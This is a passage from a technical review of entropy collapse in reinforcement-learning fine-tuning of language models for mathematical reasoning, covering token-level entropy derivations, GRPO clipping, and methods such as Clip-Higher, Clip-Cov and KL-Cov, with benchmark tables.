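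The other 80% of tokens still appeared in the responses, but the model did not learn from them directly. Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem. In cells with an arrow, the first figure comes from training on all tokens and the second from training on the top 20%.

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Increase in response length |
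|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% → 34.6% | 25.4% → 26.3% | 53.7% → 54.2% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2% → 50.4% | 38.1% → 42.9% | 61.4% → 64.4% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8% → 63.5% | 45.6% → 56.7% | 66.6% → 70.7% | 24% |

Leaving out most of the tokens did not reduce average performance at any model size, and the gain grew with model size. It was largest on the hardest benchmarks. The 11-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to about three of its 30 problems. The 32-billion-parameter model gained only half a point on MATH500, where it already scored 94%. That model also did better on LiveCodeBench's programming tasks, although its training data was mostly mathematics.

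The smallest model did about equally well when trained on the top 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens by entropy. It did much worse when trained on only the bottom 80%, even though that is four times as many tokens as the top 20%. The two larger models did slightly worse with the top 10% than with the top 20%, and much worse with all the tokens. The runs that used the top 20% also kept the highest policy entropy until accuracy began to level off. Wang and colleagues suggest that this encouraged exploration, and that the smallest model lacked the capacity to benefit from it.

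This explanation is plausible, but the models trained on the top 20% also wrote longer responses, which may have helped them on hard problems. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the largest model, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 63.5% to 68.1%. Length cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because the 14-billion-parameter model had the largest increase in length but not the largest gain.

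Dropping 80% of the tokens is also a smaller change than it sounds. When the model draws a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$. At an entropy of 0.01 nats, the likeliest token has a probability of about 0.999, so drawing it gives a gradient of about 0.001, compared with 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens. Half of all tokens had entropy this low, and most of them would have contributed little anyway. The exceptions are the rare draws of a very unlikely token, which give a gradient close to 1. The entropy filter removes those too if they occur where the model is otherwise certain, so some of the benefit may come from ignoring occasional mistakes.

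### Later tests of the 80/20 result

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, tested a filter that considers both the entropy at a position and the token that the model drew there. They define the relative surprisal index as

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t=1+\frac{\ln p(y_t)}{H_t}$$

This index is 1 minus the ratio of the token's surprisal to the average surprisal at that position. In the Australian example, where the average surprisal (the entropy) is 0.80 nats, the index is 0.56 for Canberra, −1.01 for Sydney and −1.87 for Melbourne. An entropy filter treats the three cities alike because they share a position. Lv and colleagues keep only tokens whose index lies within a range that extends further below zero than above it. This removes very predictable tokens and very surprising ones that could destabilise training. With a range of −1.5 to 0.6, the model would learn from Canberra and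 Sydney but not from Melbourne.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on problems from AIME and AMC. Their filter raised Avg@32 by 2 to 3 points over ordinary GRPO and consistently beat the 80/20 rule. It also produced shorter responses than GRPO, so selecting tokens can improve accuracy without the longer responses that Wang and colleagues saw. The result fits the possibility that removing rare, surprising tokens accounts for some of the benefit, and it suggests that entropy alone is not the best way to choose which tokens to train on.

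*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) argues against excluding low-entropy tokens from training. It treats them as carrying knowledge, and high-entropy tokens as carrying the logic of an argument. Its method trains on both together but constrains them differently. It aims to preserve the base model's knowledge while allowing more exploration at the high-entropy tokens.

There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Wang and colleagues tried the Llama 3.1 8B base model, but it solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so they first had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training on the top 20% of tokens then beat training on all of them, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing. Lv and colleagues trained models of at most 7 billion parameters, close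 to the size at which the 80/20 rule had made almost no difference, so their comparison does not test the large gains reported at 32 billion.

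## Why do reinforcement learning updates lower entropy?

Rewarding a token that is already likely usually lowers token entropy, while rewarding an unlikely one usually raises it. Entropy falls during training mainly because high-scoring responses tend to consist of tokens that were already likely. GRPO's clipping usually lowers entropy further by cancelling updates that would have raised it. Researchers have described this process in terms of covariance, entropy flow and surprisal. They agree on the main mechanism, but they use different approximations and disagree about how unequal the entropy-lowering and entropy-raising effects are.

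### The covariance formula

Suppose an update changes each logit $z_i$ at one position by a small amount $\Delta z_i$. Ignoring terms that contain squares of these changes, the softmax formula gives

$$\Delta p_i\approx p_i\,(\Delta z_i-\overline{\Delta z}),\qquad \overline{\Delta z}=\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. The derivative of $-p_i\ln p_i$ is $-\ln p_i-1$. The changes in probability add up to zero, so the −1 has no effect, and the change in entropy is

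$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_i\ln p_i\,\Delta p_i=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\,(\Delta z_i-\overline{\Delta z})=-\mathrm{Cov}_{i\sim p}(\ln p_i,\Delta z_i)$$

When the logits of likely tokens rise more than those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues used this result to explain entropy collapse.

If only token $k$'s logit changes, the formula reduces to $\Delta H\approx-p_k(\ln p_k+H)\,\Delta z_k$. The table applies it to the Australian example, where the entropy is 0.802 nats.

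| Token | Probability | $\ln p+H$ | Change in entropy if its logit rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.445 | −0.031 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | −0.808 | +0.016 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | −1.501 | +0.015 |

Recomputing the softmax exactly gives entropy changes of −0.0315 for Canberra and +0.0151 for Melbourne, close to the approximation. The entropy change switches sign at a token probability of $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here (one divided by the 2.2 effective choices).

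### How rewards move the logits

When the model draws token $a$ and the response has advantage $A$, a basic policy-gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta A\,(\mathbb{I}[i=a]-p_i)$$

With a positive advantage, the drawn token's logit rises and all the others fall, the likelier ones by more. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, put this into the entropy formula and obtained

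$$\Delta H\approx-\eta A\Bigl(S_a-\sum_i p_iS_i\Bigr),\qquad S_i=p_i(\ln p_i+H)$$

Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on the sign of the advantage and on whether the sampled token was likely or unlikely, which gives four cases. The table shows them for $\eta A=\pm0.1$, using Hao and colleagues' names.

| Token drawn | Advantage | Name | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
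| Canberra (likely) | Positive | Exploitation | −0.014 |
| Melbourne (unlikely) | Positive | Exploration | +0.032 |
| Melbourne (unlikely) | Negative | Suppression | −0.032 |
| Canberra (likely) | Negative | Error correction | +0.014 |

Rewarding Canberra, the most likely answer, concentrates probability on it, and penalising it spreads probability to the other answers. Rewarding Melbourne, an unlikely answer, makes the distribution more even, and penalising it moves probability from Melbourne mostly to Canberra.

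Wang, Xie and colleagues tested the four cases by training a model on only some of its tokens. In rewarded responses, entropy fell when they trained only on tokens with a positive $S$, which are the likely ones, and rose when they trained only on the others. In penalised responses, both effects reversed.

### Why the entropy-lowering cases win

Exploitation is more common than exploration because the model samples likely tokens more often than unlikely ones. It draws Canberra seven times as often as Melbourne, and in real responses the most likely token often has a probability close to 1. A rewarded response therefore contains many likely tokens and few unlikely ones, and they all receive the same advantage. *STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) argues that the many likely tokens therefore lower entropy, and the few unlikely ones have too little influence to offset this.

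But frequency alone cannot explain the fall, because the rarer draws have larger effects. Suppose every token in the example gets the same positive advantage, with $\eta A=0.1$. Drawing Canberra lowers entropy by 0.0141 nats and happens 70% of the time. Drawing Sydney raises it by 0.0332 nats and happens 20% of the time, and drawing Melbourne raises it by 0.0321 nats and happens 10% of the time. The average change is exactly zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds for any distribution, as do Luo and colleagues.

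Entropy falls on average only if the advantage is related to how likely the token was. Suppose Canberra earns a reward of 1 and the other two cities earn 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.7 gives an advantage of +0.3 for Canberra and −0.7 for the others. With a step size of 0.1, entropy falls by an average of 0.0099 nats per update. If Melbourne were the rewarded answer instead, entropy would rise by 0.0032 nats, and it would start to fall only after Melbourne had become likely enough.

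Reinforcement learning therefore lowers entropy wherever the model's existing preferences are mostly right, which is common in practice. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that their version of the covariance also mostly pushed entropy down, and suggest that safe, likely responses tend to be correct more often than unusual ones. Jin and colleagues identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse.

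A fall in entropy can lead to further falls, which Luo and colleagues call a self-reinforcing loop. As the distribution narrows, the model samples unlikely tokens less often, so there are fewer chances to raise entropy by rewarding them. The loop eventually slows because updates change entropy very little at positions where the model is nearly certain. Xu and colleagues estimated that the total entropy change per update was strongly negative for about 50 steps, then approached zero as the policy's entropy ran out.

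### GRPO's clipped objective

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that wrote them. The probability ratio measures the difference for each token:

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

Training then maximises

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\min\Bigl(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\Bigr)$$

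where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the two limits to the nearer limit. Some versions average within each response first.

Because the objective takes the minimum, each limit applies to only one sign of the advantage. If the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, the token's gradient is zero, so its term stops raising the token's probability. The gradient is also zero if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, which stops the term from lowering the probability further. Both $\varepsilon$ values are usually 0.2, so the ratio can move between 0.8 and 1.2 before clipping starts.

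Clipping mostly affects unlikely tokens because the same change in logit changes their ratios more. In the Australian example, Melbourne reaches the upper limit when its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.12, which takes an increase of 0.20 in its logit. Canberra would have to go from 0.7 to 0.84, which takes an increase of 0.81. A token that starts with a probability above 0.833 cannot reach the upper limit, since its probability cannot exceed 1. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most involved unlikely tokens.

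The upper limit therefore mainly cancels exploration updates, which raise entropy by rewarding unlikely tokens, so clipping there lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update. The lower limit mainly cancels suppression updates, which lower entropy by penalising unlikely tokens, so clipping there raises entropy. A larger threshold means less clipping, so increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ tends to raise entropy and increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ tends to lower it.

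The number of updates per batch also matters, because clipping has no effect at the start of the first update, when the ratio is 1 for every token. Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster when both thresholds were 0.2, but rise faster when $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ was 0.28.

### Training on random rewards

With real rewards, the effect of clipping is hard to separate from the effect of learning which answers are right. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* removed the second effect by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The advantage is then unrelated to the tokens, so the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy on average. The paper's main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on GSM8K with groups of eight responses.

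With both thresholds at 0.2, entropy fell even though the rewards were random and contained no information, so the upper threshold had the stronger effect. Entropy rose when the researchers removed the upper threshold and kept the lower one. With equal thresholds, entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models and with random rewards drawn from other distributions, including a normal distribution.

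The paper's proof of these directions applies only at positions where one token is almost certain. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that token needs a probability of about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training with real rewards and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers many positions, but not the uncertain ones that account for most of the entropy, so evidence for those has to come from experiments.

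One experiment supports the idea that the effect depends on the shape of the distribution. Researchers gave a model random weights, which made its next-token distributions almost uniform, and trained it on random rewards. Clipping almost never occurred with thresholds of 0.2, so they lowered them to 0.02. Even then, entropy varied by less than 0.0001 nats over 30 passes through the data.

Another experiment measured the effect of clipping on a single update with real rewards. The researchers made one ordinary update to Qwen2.5-3B and copied the resulting model four times. They then made the next update to each copy with a different clipping setting, using neither limit, only the lower, only the upper, or both. They repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch and measured entropy on the same text each time.

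| Limit added | Other limit off | Other limit on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.0005 nats | +0.0006 nats |
| Upper | −0.0016 nats | −0.0015 nats |

After one update, entropy was about 0.0009 nats lower with both limits than with neither. This difference is small, but a training run contains thousands of updates. The test is useful because it used a complete model and AdamW, a standard optimiser, whereas the proofs treat each position's logits as separate parameters.

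*Exploration vs Exploitation* found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with random rewards. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, although clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. The covariance formula predicts no change without clipping, so it cannot explain the rise, which the paper attributes to terms the formula omits. When there are only two possible tokens, these terms lower entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824 and raise it if the probability is higher. A rise is plausible because language models give one token nearly all the probability at most positions.

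With real rewards, the link between advantage and likelihood is enough to cause collapse even without clipping. When *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* removed the upper limit in training with real rewards, entropy still fell, though it was higher than with both limits. Xu and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO, with eight updates per batch, to a version with one update per batch, where clipping never acts. Entropy collapsed almost identically in both, although the single-update version used a higher learning rate.

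### What "clip-high" and "clip-lower" mean

Papers use "clip-high" to mean two different things. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, it means cancelling updates at the upper limit, which lowers entropy. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), it means the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ itself, and increasing that threshold raises entropy because it makes such cancellations rarer.

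| Term | Where | Meaning | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-high | *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* | Cancelling updates at the upper limit | Lowers it |
| Clip-high | *Learning on the Job* | The threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | Increasing the threshold raises it |
| Clip-Higher | Jin and colleagues | Increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28 | Raises it |
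| Clip-low | *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* | Cancelling updates at the lower limit | Raises it |
| Clip-Lower | Jin and colleagues | Increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28 | Lowers it |

"Clip-Lower" moves the lower limit on the ratio from 0.8 down to 0.72, which allows more suppression. Jin and colleagues write that raising the lower threshold, meaning the limit $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, protects entropy. This agrees with Hao and colleagues, who write that increasing $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ makes collapse worse, because the limit falls as $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ rises. The safest way to compare papers is to look up the values of $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$.

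### Do the newer accounts disagree with the covariance account?

The covariance formula describes the average effect of an update over all the tokens the model could have drawn, and the token-level accounts mostly refine it by describing the effect of the token the model did draw. Wang, Xie and colleagues show that averaging their formula over the possible draws gives another covariance, between the advantage and $S$. The "entropy sensitivity function" that Luo and colleagues build from surprisal is the same expression, $S_a-\sum_i p_iS_i$, in different notation. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also splits the effect into the advantage and a term that depends only on the token and its distribution.

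The token-level terms are practical to use because an algorithm can calculate them from probabilities it already has. The original covariance at a single position requires the advantage of every token in the vocabulary, so GRPO cannot evaluate it, since it computes advantages only for the tokens the model sampled.

Xu and colleagues use the term entropy flow for adding up token-level effects in two groups, updates that raise entropy and updates that lower it. Entropy collapses when the total decrease keeps exceeding the total increase. This is another way of describing a positive covariance, but it also shows which tokens contribute. In a run with a raised upper threshold, most tokens clipped at the upper limit had entropy-raising updates and most clipped at the lower limit had entropy-lowering ones, as the four cases predict.

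Papers disagree about how accurately the covariance predicts changes in entropy. Cui and colleagues report that its values matched the observed changes exactly. Hao and colleagues compared estimates with the true changes during GRPO training of three models and found rank correlations of only 0.04 to 0.08 for the covariance estimate, against 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. They object that the covariance estimate assumes entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. This objection concerns how to combine many positions and doesn't affect the derivation for a single position. Over longer stretches of training, a covariance approximation in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of change between checkpoints in 95.5% of cases.

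The token-level formulas also differ. In the formulas from Hao and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, the sign changes at a probability of $e^{-H}$, as it does when only one logit moves. The formula used by Wang, Xie and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues includes the changes to all the other logits, which raises the threshold, from 0.45 to about 0.60 in the Australian example. The formulas give the same sign for clearly likely and clearly unlikely tokens, but can give different signs for those in between.

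The two papers disagree more about how uneven the two flows are. Xu and colleagues call the flow severely imbalanced. Luo and colleagues argue that large opposing effects mostly cancel, leaving a small net change. Under their assumptions, the net change's share of the total shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as the response length $T$ grows. Part of the disagreement may come from the formula Xu and colleagues use, which does not average to zero when every token has the same advantage. If Luo and colleagues are right, a slight change in how much each token counts could make entropy rise instead of fall. That would fit the clipping results, where raising one threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 reversed the trend.

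## How do the proposed interventions keep entropy up?

Researchers have tried to prevent entropy collapse by changing the training objective, the clipping thresholds, the updates of selected tokens, the advantages and the training data. Nearly all of these methods can raise policy entropy, but it is difficult to hold it at a useful level. Entropy falls towards zero if the setting is too weak, and can rise until the model writes nonsense if it is too strong. KL-Cov, one of the best-known methods, raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2% by restricting the updates of one token in 5,000.

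### The entropy bonus

The oldest method, the entropy bonus, adds the average token entropy to the objective $J$, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$:

$$J_{\text{bonus}}=J+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i,t}H_{i,t}$$

The entropy bonus comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises its reward plus a multiple of its policy's entropy so that it keeps trying different actions. Cui and colleagues trace this approach to Ziebart and colleagues (2008) and Haarnoja and colleagues (2017, 2018).

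The entropy bonus doesn't depend on whether a token is correct. In the Australian example, it lowers the logit for Canberra and raises the logits for Sydney and Melbourne. In a real vocabulary, it also slightly raises the logits of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

A simple case shows why the entropy coefficient $\alpha$ is hard to set. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the model maximises its expected reward plus $\alpha$ times its entropy. The best policy gives a token with reward $r$ a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. With three tokens, doubling $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.1 leaves the rewarded token's probability above 0.999. With 100,000 tokens, the same change cuts that probability from 0.9998 to 0.18 and raises the entropy from 0.004 to 9.9 nats. In training, one reward covers a whole response, so the workable coefficients differ,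 but experiments have found similarly abrupt changes.

The table compares tests by Cui and colleagues with tests from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Skywork-OR1 reasoning models.

| Coefficient | Cui and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Little effect | Entropy collapses |
| 0.0005 | Not tested | Entropy eventually explodes |
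| 0.001 | Little effect | Entropy eventually explodes |
| 0.005 | Entropy is stable, but accuracy is no better | Entropy eventually explodes |
| 0.01 | Entropy explodes | Entropy explodes soonest |

A coefficient of 0.001 was too weak in one set-up and too strong in the other. The training data alone can make this difference. When He et al. ran the same configuration with this coefficient on two sets of mathematics problems, entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other. The bonus can also improve accuracy when the coefficient suits the run. In an early experiment by the same team, a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the entropy collapse more than 0.001 did and led to better test scores.

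The bonus can also gain influence during a run even if its coefficient is fixed. When all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, they add nothing to the reward part of the gradient but still add to the entropy part. This happens more often as more prompts become too easy. He et al. drop these groups of responses from each batch to avoid this.

A related method penalises the KL divergence between the model and the version it started from. Cui and colleagues found that this kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. In the second stage of Skywork's training, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 quickly pulled the model back towards its starting point, and the model's score on AIME 2024 hardly improved. The Skywork team left the penalty out of its final models.

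### A coefficient that adjusts itself

Instead of fixing the coefficient, He and colleagues set a target entropy and adjust the coefficient after every training step. If $e_k$ is the policy entropy at step $k$, the rule is

$$c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+\Delta & \text{if } e_k<e_{\text{target}}\\ c_k-\Delta & \text{if } e_k>e_{\text{target}}\end{cases}\qquad
\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } e_k\le e_{\text{target}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

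The coefficient of the adaptive entropy bonus, $c$, starts at $c_0=0$. The target entropy is 0.2 nats and the step size $\Delta$ is 0.005, so three consecutive steps below the target raise $c$ to 0.015. Even a fixed coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode in the paper's tests. The adaptive version can use such values because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy rises above the target.

The rule as printed also needs to keep $c$ from falling below zero. If entropy starts above the target and stays there for 100 steps, $c$ falls to −0.5. When entropy later drops below the target, the bonus would push it down further. He et al. state elsewhere that the coefficient cannot be negative, so their code presumably stops $c$ at zero.

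With this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2 nats through all stages of training, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose steadily. The rule also prevented collapse and improved test scores in a run with four updates per batch, but entropy became unstable. He and colleagues suspect that the entropy bonus raised the probability of many unwanted tokens because it covers the whole vocabulary. They recommend the rule only for runs with one or two updates per batch.

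The rule requires choosing a target entropy instead of a coefficient, and there is no established way to choose either. Jin and colleagues tried setting the target to the model's entropy before training, which was 0.37 nats on 1,000 training prompts.

### A higher upper clipping threshold

*DAPO* (2025) introduced Clip-Higher, which raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ from 0.2 to 0.28 and leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ at 0.2. The change is meant to let the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more, since most tokens that reach the upper clipping limit are unlikely ones. In DAPO's early runs, the tokens that reached it had an average probability below 0.2.

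For a token with a probability of 0.01, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.28 only moves the limit for a single batch from 0.012 to 0.0128. The difference builds up when a token keeps earning rewards. If its probability rose to the limit with each batch, it would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2, and 16 with a threshold of 0.28. DAPO doesn't raise the lower threshold, because that would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

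Clip-Higher increased both the entropy and the variety of responses. When DAPO added its techniques to GRPO one at a time, Clip-Higher raised Qwen2.5-32B's Avg@32 on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. The full set raised it from 30% to 50%, so Clip-Higher directly contributed only 2 of the 20 points, although it might have contributed more or less if the techniques had been added in a different order.

The useful range of thresholds can be narrow. He et al. tested three higher values in a run with four updates per batch. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the fall in entropy and improved test scores, but 0.28 made entropy rise sharply and did not improve them. Cui et al. used 0.28 and saw early gains, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined.

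Clip-Higher also depends on making several updates per batch, because clipping never acts on the first one. He and colleagues report that making only one update per batch also protects entropy. In their tests, entropy fell gradually with one update but collapsed quickly with two or four, and the single-update run had the best final test scores. Xu and colleagues, however, saw almost the same collapse with one update as with eight. One possible reason for the difference is that He and colleagues started from a model already fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning.

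### Restricting a few influential tokens

Clip-Higher permits more of the updates that raise entropy. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, restrict updates that lower it. Building on the covariance formula for entropy change, they give each of the $N$ sampled tokens in a batch a score

$$c_i=\Bigl(\ln\pi(y_i)-\frac1N\sum_j\ln\pi(y_j)\Bigr)\Bigl(A_i-\frac1N\sum_jA_j\Bigr)$$

The average of these scores is the covariance between log-probability and advantage. A token scores high if it is more likely than average and its response did well, or if it is less likely than average and its response did badly.

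Clip-Cov sets the gradients to zero for a small share $r$ of all tokens, chosen at random from those whose scores lie between two limits, $\omega_{\text{low}}$ and $\omega_{\text{high}}$. Cui and colleagues used $r=0.0002$ with limits of 1 and 5, so an update on 256,000 tokens would lose the gradients of about 51.

KL-Cov instead takes the share $k$ of tokens with the highest scores and adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote them. With $r_i$ for a token's probability ratio, its term in the objective becomes

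$$r_iA_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\bigr)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ was 1, and $k$ was 0.002 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.0002 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The penalty and its gradient are both zero while the two policies are identical, so KL-Cov has no effect on the first update from a batch. Cui and colleagues made eight updates per batch. With only one update per batch, KL-Cov would do nothing, but Clip-Cov would still work.

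Such a small share of tokens can matter because most of the scores cancel out. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003 over all tokens but 3.1 among the top 0.2%. That small group added about 0.006 to the overall average, twice the actual figure, so the remaining tokens' scores averaged slightly below zero. This fits Luo and colleagues' argument that large opposing effects leave a small net change in entropy.

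With these settings, the methods mostly restrict penalties on unlikely tokens, which the previous section called suppression. If the average surprisal is 0.25 nats and the average advantage is zero, the first factor in the score is at most 0.25 for a rewarded token. With eight responses per prompt, the highest possible advantage is 2.65, so the score is at most 0.66, below Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1. Rewarded tokens can reach that limit only if the average surprisal is above 0.38 nats. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a response with an advantage of −0.58 scores 2.5, which is above the limit. At low entropy, Clip-Cov would therefore rarely select rewarded tokens the model is already confident about, although Luv Verma's practical guide *What Broke & Why* describes it as limiting the reinforcement of those choices.

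Cui and colleagues trained both models on mathematics problems and tested them on seven benchmarks. Scores on AIME are Avg@32.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 21.2% | 9.6% | 78.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clip-Higher | 18.1% | 11.5% | 79.2% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Clip-Cov | 22.1% | 15.8% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KL-Cov | 22.6% | 12.9% | 80.8% | 40.6% |
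| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Clip-Higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% | 52.2% |

The gains were much larger for the 32-billion-parameter model. KL-Cov improved its AIME scores by about 15 points in both years, or four to five problems out of 30. Clip-Higher came close on AIME 2024 but lost seven points on MATH500. When entropy had levelled off in the GRPO run, it was still more than ten times as high in the KL-Cov run, where responses kept getting longer. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model had learned more in pretraining that it could use once it was free to explore.

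The reported averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores. For the smaller model, the plain means are 41.7% for Clip-Cov and 41.1% for KL-Cov, the reverse of their reported order, so these results do not establish which method is better at that size. Clip-Cov scored slightly lower than GRPO on AMC problems with both models.

Both methods let researchers raise entropy, either by clipping more tokens or by increasing $\beta$, and KL-Cov keeps it steadier. Cui and colleagues leave open which level is best. The code change is a few lines, and verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of an open-source training library, includes a script that trains the smaller model with KL-Cov on a single machine.

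Clip-Cov can fail late in training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 but 0.2% at step 4,000, and it did not recover. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Around that time, most updates had no differences in reward, and Clip-Cov was not selecting any tokens. When every response to every prompt fails, all the advantages are zero, so every token's score is zero and none reaches the lower limit for selection. Clip-Cov can slow the loss of entropy while the model is still learning, but it cannot restart learning once rewards stop varying.

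### Changing the advantages

Another approach keeps every token's update but changes its size. *Reasoning with Exploration* adds a term based on token entropy to each advantage:

$$A_t'=A_t+\min\Bigl(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Bigr)$$

The settings are $\kappa=2$ and, for GRPO, $\alpha=0.4$. Training treats $H_t$ as a constant, so the term does not directly raise entropy as the entropy bonus does. It makes rewards larger and penalties smaller where the model is uncertain, and the cap keeps it from turning a penalty into a reward. Where the entropy is 0.80 nats, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +2.05 and one of −0.58 becomes −0.29. At 0.01 nats, both barely change.

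The method makes the model more certain at words that guide the reasoning, such as "first" and "because", even though it is meant to encourage exploration. The extra term shrinks as entropy falls, which limits this effect. Daixuan Cheng and colleagues, who developed the method, say its goal is longer and deeper reasoning rather than more randomness. They report higher single-attempt accuracy and higher pass@k, with up to 256 attempts, than baselines that already used Clip-Higher.

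It is less clear how the term produces these gains. Where the cap does not apply, the term is the same whichever token the model draws. Adding the same amount to every possible token's advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that equal advantages leave entropy unchanged on average. If two of eight responses are correct, the cap on wrong responses applies only where entropy exceeds 0.72 nats. Unless the gains depend on chance variation between samples, they must therefore come mostly from positions where the model is very uncertain or from the clipping of later updates.

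STARE, from Luo and colleagues, changes token weights according to surprisal and the sign of the advantage. It can increase the weights in the two cases that raise entropy (rewarding unlikely tokens and penalising likely ones) or reduce them in the two that lower it. Small changes could be enough to keep entropy up. In the Australian example, where equal positive advantages leave entropy unchanged on average, giving Sydney and Melbourne 10% more weight would raise entropy by about 0.001 nats per update.

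Luo and colleagues tested the four changes individually and in four pairs. All eight variants slowed the entropy collapse and beat a GRPO baseline, scoring 39.6% to 44.2% on AIME 2024 and 19.9% to 24.2% on AIME 2025. The best AIME 2024 score came from strengthening one entropy-raising case alone, so combining changes brought no clear benefit. Models trained with STARE also wrote more phrases reflecting on or correcting their own work.

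On-policy entropy flow optimization, from Xu and colleagues, works with one update per batch, a setting in which Clip-Higher and KL-Cov have no effect. It uses their estimates of how each token changes entropy and aims to correct the imbalance between updates that lower entropy and updates that raise it. The correction depends on the estimates having the right sign. Xu and colleagues' formula and the one used in STARE can give opposite signs for tokens of intermediate probability, so the two methods could treat the same token in opposite ways.

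### Sampling and training data

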